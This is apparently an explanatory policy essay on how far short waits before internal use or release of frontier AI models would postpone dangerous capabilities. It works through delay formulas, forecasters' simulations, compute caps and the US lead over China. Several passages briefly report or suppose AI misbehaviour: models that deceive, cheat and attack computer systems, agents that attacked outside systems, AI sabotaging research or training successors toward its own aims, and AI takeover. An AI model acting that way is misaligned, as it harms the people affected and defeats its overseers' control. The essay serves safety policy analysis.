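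A fixed date protects the testers better. If a rule had guaranteed AISI 20 working days to examine Claude Opus 4.6, it would not have had to finish in three, and Anthropic could not have shortened the period even with a launch close. The objection is that a harmless model waits as long as a dangerous one, whatever the testers find.

A fixed minimum wait seems better for inspection, provided the rule also guarantees outside testers access to the final version. Repairs to the model need a condition for release, preferably one that someone other than the developer judges. Neither rule suits software repair very well, because that work has no natural end. The most practical rule there may be a fixed head start for defenders, with the developer reporting the worst flaws in the most widely used software first.

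## How far would short waits postpone dangerous AI capabilities?

Short waits would probably postpone the most dangerous AI capabilities by weeks or a few months. In forecasters' simulations, a 14-day delay on internal use postponed them by about two to five weeks, depending on the capability, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law postponed them by about two to five months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and some of his critics think many years are necessary.

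All these figures come from forecasting models, and nobody has observed such a delay. The results depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is disputed.

### Why research continues during the wait

Delaying internal use of a model affects the people who build the next one, so the delay matters more as AI does more of their work. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

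Researchers keep working during the wait, using the model they already have. Suppose each new model takes 120 days of work at the speed researchers reach with Model 1, and each model doubles their speed. Without a wait, they would build Model 2 in 120 days, Model 3 in 60, Model 4 in 30 and Model 5 in 15.

With a 14-day wait, they finish Model 2 but keep using Model 1 for two weeks. In that time they do 14 of the 120 days of work needed for Model 3. They then use Model 2 to do the other 106 at double speed, which takes 53 days, so Model 3 takes 67 days instead of 60.

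| Model under construction | Days without a wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| Model 4 | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| Model 5 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 225 | 246 | 21 |

Each wait costs seven days rather than 14, because the old model is half as fast rather than useless. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *D* days costs:

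delay = *D* × (1 − 1/*r*)

This holds as long as the wait ends before researchers finish the next model. When *r* is 2, a 14-day wait causes a delay of seven days. When *r* is 1.1, the delay is just over one day. The wait therefore causes very little delay unless each new model speeds up research a lot.

The added week also matters more as the work gets faster, lengthening the time for Model 3 by 12% and for Model 5 by 47%. Without a wait, the building times would keep halving, and in theory any number of new models would fit into 240 days. A wait prevents this because the models that researchers may use over the next two weeks already exist today. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei, who compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

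### What the simulations found

The AI Futures Project measures delay to two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock measured delay to superintelligence, which comes after both.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
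|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland assumes that a company keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. He assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls this generous, and Amodei's wording would probably exempt minor updates. A company could then use a series of minor updates without waiting, which would shorten the real delay. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the delays could be much smaller or much larger.

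Most of the difference between the two sets of results probably comes from their end points, since Gould and Bostock's larger figures are for a later milestone. While people still do part of the research, having to use a slightly older model slows it only a little. Once AI does all of it, the speed of research depends heavily on which model the company is allowed to use, and the delays add up from one model to the next.

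The two sets agree quite well, but they are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so any error in it would probably affect both.

A longer wait also produces less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, the 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as the 14-day wait but postpones superintelligence only 3.4 times as much. One likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress, so a model of any given age is less far behind the newest one.

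### How much the results depend on AI's share of the work

Within a few months, the project's forecasts shifted by much more than any delay in the table. In August 2026, the team member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of full research automation before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The estimated delay could still be roughly right even if the forecast date is wrong, but only if the forecasting model captures how much research depends on AI.

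In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. When he counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI's share is 50%, the same calculation gives about 1.4. A wait can reduce only the part of the speedup that comes from AI, so on Tadepalli's account it would achieve less than the simulations suggest, at least for now.

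*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better training methods come from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on computing power. In its equations, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The equations have no separate input for the help that researchers get from AI, so under them, a rule that made researchers use an older AI model but didn't reduce their computing power would presumably cause no delay.

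This assumption rules out a runaway in which AI improves itself through better software alone, and the paper acknowledges that it is contestable. It looks less plausible now than it did in November 2025, because AI has taken over more of the research. Still, two reasonable-looking sets of equations can give very different results for the same wait.

### Delaying one training run

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off pretraining, the first and longest stage, until at least January. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

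The six-week training delay achieves less than the 14-day wait because it happens only once, while the wait applies again to each new frontier model. Research also continues during the six weeks. If Anthropic's staff find better training methods in December, they can use them in January, and the run will produce a better model than it would have in November. Wang gave the same reason for not blocking training in her proposal.

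*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that extra time is most useful in a critical window, when safety work has the most effect. A pause that ends before the window opens may add no time inside it and could even shorten it. Since nobody knows when the window will open, the essay recommends limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen. An internal-use delay partly adjusts itself, because it slows research most when AI is speeding research up most.

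Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, so the two or three days are not a fair measure of the training delay's value to the company. If it fixes a serious weakness before January, the delay will have been useful even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. He estimated that one 14-day wait for each generation would gain the company 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.

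In this sum, Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that nothing accumulates, such as untested ideas, that would let the company catch up afterwards. He chose these assumptions to be generous to Anthropic, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

If research continues at half speed during each wait, as in the invented example, six waits postpone dangerous capabilities by 42 days instead of 84. That is close to Gould and Bostock's 37 days, but partly by luck, since the six generations and the doubling are both guesses.

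Häggström writes that he would normally be happy with three more months of life, but that Anthropic could instead abandon the project altogether. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He thinks careful work can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and Häggström therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the project is, rather than about whether the right delay is 37 days or 84. Häggström thinks it will probably end in disaster, in which case almost any short delay is inadequate.

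### How much time would be enough

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these faults directly.

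The proposed waits would gain much less than a year. Gould and Bostock estimate delays of 126 days, about a third of a year, and 37 days, about a tenth. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that rate, postponing it by a year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because each extra day of waiting adds less delay.

However, Amodei's outline for a law also includes a separate principle on pacing the frontier, and he would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not gain an extra year or two in their current form, which does not rule out a stronger version doing so.

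The AI Futures Project wants superintelligence delayed by many years. Lifland doesn't think a year or two is enough for researchers to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario the project would like to see, in which an international effort holds off superintelligence until 2040. Compared with a delay that long, the difference between a two-week wait and a four-month wait hardly matters.

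How much a delay reduces the risk also depends on what developers do during it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to the risks at each level of capability.

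In Gan's main simulation, moving computing power from customers to safety research cut the chance of catastrophe without delaying any capability. The chance fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when it started lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

Those percentages depend on assumptions about the risks and the benefit of safety research, so they can't show that delay is nearly worthless. But they suggest that a developer may gain less by waiting 14 days with no extra spending on safety than by keeping its schedule and doing far more safety research.

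### Practice for a longer wait

The best argument for a short wait may be that it prepares for a longer one. Lifland calls Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible" as a delay and thinks it would also be good practice in using this method. A company has to work out which projects count as capabilities research, keep the new model out of them and show its evaluators that it has done so. A gap in the rules is easier to discover during a two-week experiment than after a law has imposed a wait of several months.

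The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has left open the possibility of a longer wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes the nine-month rule that Wang cites. If each day of waiting still delayed superintelligence by 2.1 days, that rule would postpone it by about a year and a half. That estimate is probably too high, because the delay per day of waiting shrinks as waits get longer, but it is at least in the range Amodei wants.

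A nine-month rule would also delay the point at which the AI doing a company's research is capable enough to sabotage that research, or to train the next model to serve the AI's own aims. A 14-day wait would delay this by at most two weeks for any given model, which gives evaluators little time to find such behaviour.

But practice is useful only if a longer wait follows. Anthropic has not committed to one, and Häggström's complaint about the company's conditions applies here too. If no law is passed, the 14 days might remain an experiment.

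### Limits on computing power

Another way to slow progress is to limit how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, the share a company uses for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share it uses to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

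Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. This is roughly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two delays are to slightly different end points. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

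An equation that Tadepalli uses helps to show why a cap could do more. In it, the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Research labour includes work by both people and AI. If a wait forces researchers to use an older model, and this makes research labour 20% less productive, progress slows by about 12%. If a cap instead cuts computing power for research from 64% of the company's total to 15%, progress slows by about 48%. The real slowdown from the cap would probably be larger, because the AI systems that do research also run on those computers.

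The cap also works immediately, even if people still do most of the research, while a wait has little effect until new models speed up the work considerably. But Larsen and Dean's plan would disrupt a developer much more than a 14-day wait, which leaves all its research computers running. Under the plan, the developer would have to take most of those computers off their current work.

Lifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waits or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term benefits. They think the two are close enough in value that if one is clearly more feasible, campaigners should push for that one.

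Either rule would require checks that companies comply. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that basic disclosures would not be reliable enough if companies tried hard to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They suggest the same records could help verify waits by showing which model a company used for which work.

### When a rival releases an equal model

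A release delay has a different limit. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and holds it back for *D* days. A rival makes an equally capable model available *G* days after 1 March. The delay can then keep that capability from the public for at most the smaller of *D* and *G*:

longest protection = min(*D*, *G*)

| Rival's equal model arrives after | Protection from a 45-day delay | Protection from a 90-day delay |
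|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| 120 days | 45 days | 90 days |

If the rival releases its model on 21 March, doubling the delay from 45 days to 90 adds no protection, but if the rival isn't ready until 29 June, the longer delay gives the full 90 days. Protection can end sooner than the formula gives, for example if someone steals the model during the delay. Some protection may also continue after the rival's release if the rival has good safeguards against misuse.

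Rival developers can release similar models within the same month, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Astra matched Fable on one general capability index and was three points behind on another. If Anthropic had held Fable back for another 90 days, people could still have used a model of about the same ability before the end of November.

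A law that delayed every US developer would remove this problem among US companies. *G* would then depend on when a developer not covered by the law released the first comparable model. Since the best open-weight model trails by about three months, a 90-day delay might keep most of its value, but extending it to 180 days might not add much.

The same reasoning applies to internal-use delays. If a company leads its nearest rival by 30 days and its own rule slows it by 37, the rival reaches a dangerous capability first, and that capability arrives at most 30 days later than it would have without the rule. This is a practical objection to Häggström's demand that Anthropic act alone. If every US company waits, the US lead over China limits the delay instead.

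### Can the United States afford longer waits?

Amodei argues that the United States could keep its lead in AI during a coordinated slowdown. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

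*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case for this. Parrack accepts that the US is only a few months ahead of China in research, but thinks its real advantage is computing power for AI, of which it has about nine times as much.

Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't split every task among more computers. If the US developer used only as much computing power for research as its Chinese rival, about 29% of its own, it could roughly match the rival's speed and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the US could run about nine times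 as many copies.

Parrack also argues that going slower might cause little overall delay. OpenAI lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents attacked outside systems, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. The US lead of a few months is insecure, because Chinese developers can close much of it almost overnight if they can steal a model's weights or train on its answers. A slower pace would give US companies time to improve their security.

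For a similar reason, Lifland and colleagues expect a US slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, a wait that sets US companies back four months would reduce their lead by less than four months.

But this could go wrong in several ways. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power in one project while US companies keep theirs separate. The nine-to-one figure combines the computing power of competing companies, so it would then overstate any single US developer's advantage. Export controls might also fail, or the US might misjudge the size of its lead and fall behind.

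A 14-day wait still seems acceptable, since the largest estimate of the delay it would cause is about five weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait is harder to judge because it could postpone the later milestones by five months, which might eliminate the whole US research lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. Whether the US could accept that depends largely on whether its computing power would let it regain its lead.

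A delay of many years would far outlast a lead of a few months, so Lifland wants an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would restart research and go as slowly as the US could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but says nobody has yet settled what that would mean in practice.
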